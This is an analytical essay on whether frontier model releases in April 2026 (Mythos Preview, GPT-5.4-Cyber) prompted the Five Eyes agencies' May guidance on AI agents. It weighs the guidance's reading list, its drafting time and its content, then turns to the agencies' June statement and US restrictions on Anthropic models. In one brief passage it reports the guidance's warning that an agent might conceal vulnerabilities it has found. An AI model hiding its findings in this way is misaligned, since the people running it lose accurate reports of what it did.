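| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| 9 April | Australia publishes its first statement on frontier models |
| 14 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| 23 April | New Zealand publishes advice on frontier models |
| April, day unknown | Canada publishes its page on frontier AI |
| 30 April | Australia updates its statement (8 May by another account) |
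| 1 May | The six agencies publish the guidance on agents |
| Early June | Canada's cyber centre gains access to Mythos Preview |
| June, before the 22nd | The US government restricts foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, and Anthropic disables both |
| 22 June | The heads of the six agencies issue a joint statement on frontier AI |

The guidance came out after the April releases, but this is weak evidence that they prompted it. Allied agencies published seven joint texts on AI security between November 2023 and March 2026, or about one every four and a half months. At that rate, the chance of a new one appearing in any given 24-day period was roughly one in six, though this estimate is crude because the texts came out at irregular intervals. AI companies also release models so often that almost any document on AI will come out soon after a release.

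### What the agencies knew

The Australian and New Zealand agencies knew about Mythos Preview before 1 May, since they had published advice that discussed it. ASD wrote in its update that it was following frontier AI "in close consultation with Five Eyes partners". One of the agencies could therefore have used that consultation to suggest a quicker release.

But most of the agencies knew the model only from others' accounts. The Canadian centre gained access in early June, when Anthropic expanded its programme, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. NCSC-NZ said on 23 June that it was using frontier models, without naming them or giving a start date. NSA reportedly had Mythos Preview in April and the British government had tested it, but the guidance contains no findings from either.

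The agencies also had reason to worry about such models before April, because OpenAI had issued a warning in December 2025. They knew about frontier AI in April, but that does not mean the April releases changed their plans.

### Dating the guidance from its links

The guidance does not give the date when work on it began, but the dates of the publications it links to show when the agencies were still editing it. The table lists the most recent of these publications with known dates.

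| Publication | Date | Place in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint principles on AI in operational technology | 3 December 2025 | Main text |
| NSA's two guides to zero trust | 8 January 2026 | Reading list |
| Canada's top ten AI security actions | March 2026 | Reading list |
| Australia's page on frontier models | 9 April 2026 | Reading list |
| Canada's page on frontier AI | April 2026 | Reading list |

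NSA's news page gives the date of the operational technology principles, and the zero-trust guides' dates are in their web addresses. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, gives the months for the two Canadian pages. The Australian supply-chain guidance is also on the reading list, but it is less useful for dating because the link could have been there since the first edition of October 2025.

The two pages on frontier AI are the only direct connection between the guidance and the April releases. Both discuss Mythos, so the agencies must have added the links to the reading list after 7 April, and probably after 9 April. This late addition was limited to the list. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.4-Cyber appears by name in the guidance, and the word "frontier" appears only in the titles of these two pages.

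The links don't show what prompted the document, because an editor who asked each agency for its current pages on AI would have ended up with the same ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort most of the list by agency, which is consistent with compiling it this way.

The list also has gaps that would be odd in a response to the April releases. It omits NCSC-UK's post on why defenders need to be ready for frontier AI, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes on its own page. New Zealand's April advice is missing too, though the list includes no New Zealand publications. The absence of Australia's update means little, because it came out on 30 April at the earliest, probably too late to include.

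A passage in the section on future risks suggests that part of the guidance was written before the reading list. In it, the agencies say that existing catalogues of threats concentrate on LLMs and may miss attacks unique to agents. Their examples are MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, and OWASP's 2025 list of risks for LLMs. Yet their reading list includes OWASP's list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, which covers this subject.

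The simplest explanation is that somebody wrote the complaint before the agentic list came out, and somebody else added the list later without changing the passage. OWASP labels the list "for 2026", so it probably appeared around the turn of the year, which would make the passage older than Mythos Preview. The drafters may also not have coordinated with each other. The agencies recommend OWASP's project and MITRE ATLAS in the deployment section as up-to-date sources on the risks of agentic AI, which is also hard to reconcile with the complaint.

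### Whether 24 days was enough

If the April releases prompted the guidance, the agencies had 24 days to write 28 pages, agree on well over a hundred recommendations across five countries, get approval and lay out the document. If GPT-5.4-Cyber prompted it, they had 17 days.

Governments can publish quickly when they need to. Australia released its first statement on frontier models two days after Anthropic's announcement, but it was a short page from a single agency, and much of it referred readers to the agency's existing advice.

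None of the agencies has published an account of how long a joint document takes to produce. As a rough comparison, the edition of the supply-chain guidance with seven partner agencies came out about five months after Australia's own. The partners may have joined late in that period, so the work itself could have been much quicker. But they were revising a finished text, whereas the guidance on agents was new.

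Another small clue is in the published PDF, whose internal bookmarks have labels ending in "D8" and "D8a". These may refer to an eighth draft, and eight drafts would be a lot for six agencies to get through in 24 days. But the labels might instead number the designer's layouts, which could all date from the last week before publication.

The text also contains errors that a final edit would normally catch, such as "manage identity services" where the agencies must mean "managed". These errors are about the only evidence in the document that it was finished in a hurry, and they are weak evidence because government documents prepared without haste also contain errors.

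The agencies are therefore unlikely to have begun the guidance after 7 April. They could easily have finished it after that date, so the April releases could still have hastened its publication.

### Whether the guidance answers the releases

In separate statements in April, the agencies responded to the fear of faster attacks on ordinary software with advice on patching, disconnecting systems and checking code with AI. A document responding to the same events would presumably repeat at least some of this advice.

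The guidance on agents gives no advice on faster patching or taking systems off the internet. It recommends preparing for security incidents and building several layers of defence, but the agencies had recommended both for years. All five of its risk groups concern agents that an organisation runs itself.

A few passages could be connected to models that are good at hacking. The agencies warn that an agent might conceal vulnerabilities it has found, and they advise developers to test for unexpected abilities. Mythos Preview could have prompted both points, but so could the 2025 research on deception and testing.

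At one point the agencies distinguish their subject from the one that dominated the news in April. They write that industry reports on threats "emphasise platform misuse rather than threats unique to agentic AI", and they want researchers to pay more attention to the latter. Misuse of AI by attackers was the main concern about Mythos Preview, so it would be strange for the agencies to treat that concern as already well covered in a document meant to address it.

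### The explanation the agencies give

The agencies attribute the guidance to organisations' growing use of agents. In a press release reprinted by TechNation, CISA said critical infrastructure and defence organisations were increasingly deploying agents in mission-critical systems. NSA referred to risks from "the rise of agentic artificial intelligence" in the same sectors, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote that security controls were crucial as the role of agents grows. According to CDO Magazine, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, connected the guidance with President Trump's cyber strategy and US adoption of AI. None of these statements mentions Mythos Preview or GPT-5.4-Cyber.

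Press coverage at the time repeated this reasoning. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* emphasised that agents were already inside critical infrastructure and that most organisations gave them more access than they could safely monitor.

Press statements explain why a document is useful but rarely how it came about. The agencies might also have had reasons not to name Anthropic, since the guidance names no AI developer and the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company. But Australia, New Zealand and Canada had all discussed Mythos Preview openly in April, so they were not avoiding the subject in general.

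The main alternative explanation is that the agencies had already planned the guidance and chose its subject because agents were spreading. Their earlier publications fit this explanation. In March 2026, the supply-chain guidance told readers to look for advice specific to agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*, also from March, recommends restricting high-risk agents and putting human checkpoints in workflows with several agents. However, that page now refers to the April page on frontier AI, so Canada has edited it since March, and the advice on agents could also be newer.

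Several facts fit planned work and a response to the April releases equally well. The agencies knew about the models, linked to pages about them and published soon afterwards. The small group of authors also fits both, since the Five Eyes might have limited it for speed or for an unrelated reason. The text's length, subject and older passage on threat catalogues are more informative, because all three are easier to explain if the agencies were already well into the work by April.

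In Australia's update, ASD wrote that it had "a range of upcoming guidance" to help organisations. This is not evidence of a link, even though the joint guidance appeared the next day if the date on the update is correct. ASD was discussing how organisations could use AI to find weaknesses and protect their systems, and its May publication on opportunities for AI in cyber defence fits that description much better than the joint guidance does.

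### The leaders' statement of 22 June

Seven weeks after the guidance, the heads of the same six agencies published a statement that does address models with strong hacking abilities. They wrote that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's current expectations and transform both attack and defence. They added that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

They do not specify what will happen within months, and news outlets interpreted the phrase differently. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that advanced hacking models were months away from being publicly available. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, a report from the news agency AFP, said that AI could outsmart prevailing security knowledge in that time. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) said that attackers could be using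 powerful models within months.

The statement does not forecast public availability, and the agency heads write that adversaries are already using AI. They later repeat the phrase, writing that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Read this way, the warning is mainly about planning. For example, a company that reviews its defences every three years may have an outdated idea of what attackers can do.

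The agency heads recommend five practical steps:

- reduce the number of systems exposed to attack
- install patches faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- strengthen controls on identity and access
- prepare for incidents in advance

They also want defenders to use AI to find flaws and respond to attacks. They admit the steps are not new but say AI has made them urgent. Reuters called the statement "light on details", and CyberScoop noted that it cited no secret intelligence for its conclusion.

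The June statement is three pages long. The heads of the agencies signed it by name and addressed it to boards and executives, telling them that cyber risk is a leadership responsibility and that their security staff need authority and resources. It could lead a chief executive to ask whether the company patches fast enough. The May guidance, which no individual signed, is for the people who design, build and run agents, and could help them decide which credentials an agent should have.

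The two texts differ just as much in subject. The agency heads' June statement does not mention agents or the May guidance, and its advice on access concerns critical systems in general. The statement is plainly about models like Mythos Preview, but it does not name that model or any other. This weakens any argument based on the absence of model names in the guidance.

New Zealand's announcement also connected the June statement with frontier models. Two days after the statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged Canadian organisations to act on the risks of frontier AI. The agencies instead described the May guidance as a response to the spread of agents.

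Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, called the statement a "rare" call to action. If the April releases prompted it, the agencies took almost eleven weeks to produce a three-page joint response. This makes it harder to believe that they wrote the 28-page guidance, on another subject, in less than four weeks. The comparison is not exact, since nobody outside the agencies knows when work on the statement began, and later events may have prompted it.

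### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

One of those later events was a dispute between the US government and Anthropic. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to limit foreign users' access to two of its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models worldwide while it discussed the details with regulators, according to Particle.news' *Five Eyes Warns Frontier AI Will Reshape Cyber Risk in Months*. Alston Privacy, a law firm's publication, reports that officials cited national security and told Anthropic to block foreign nationals. Anthropic may have shut out everyone because a company cannot easily check its users' nationality.

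CyberScoop reported that the Trump administration imposed the controls on Fable 5 because of a threat intelligence report from Amazon. CyberScoop also reported that older Claude models and openly available Chinese ones could already do what Amazon's report described. Anthropic called the decision a "misunderstanding".

The agency heads do not mention the order, although two of them work for the government that issued it. News reports discussed the order and the statement together because both reflected concern about what the newest models could do. The order was meant to keep two models away from foreign users, whereas the statement advised organisations to prepare for attackers who have powerful AI anyway. If such abilities spread within months, restricting a single company's models can only briefly delay attackers' access to them.

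The order is also hard to reconcile with the advice to use AI for defence. It was cutting off organisations in four of the five countries behind the statement from some of the strongest models just as the agencies urged them to adopt AI. The Canadian centre had gained access to the older Mythos Preview the same month. It is unclear whether the order applied to allied governments.

The April releases, the June dispute and the general progress of AI could each explain the statement about equally well. The order and the statement came within weeks of each other, but concluding that the order prompted the statement would rely on the sequence of events, as the argument about the May guidance does.

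### Records that could settle the question

The April releases probably did not cause the guidance. The agencies would have had very little time to write it, and its advice barely addresses the problem the releases raised. It is unclear whether the releases hastened it. The agencies were evidently still editing the reading list in April, and they had a motive to publish while people were paying attention to AI security, but there is no evidence that they had planned to publish later. The releases might also have delayed the guidance, if the same staff had to stop work on it to write about frontier models.

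A dated project plan or invitation to partner agencies would be the most useful record. If Australia invited the others before 7 April, the releases did not start the work. Dated drafts would show whether the agencies added or removed anything substantial after Anthropic's announcement. A researcher would need the planned publication date and each agency's approval messages to find out whether they hurried. CISA may be the best place to ask for these records, because it is the only one of the six agencies that is not a signals intelligence agency or part of one.
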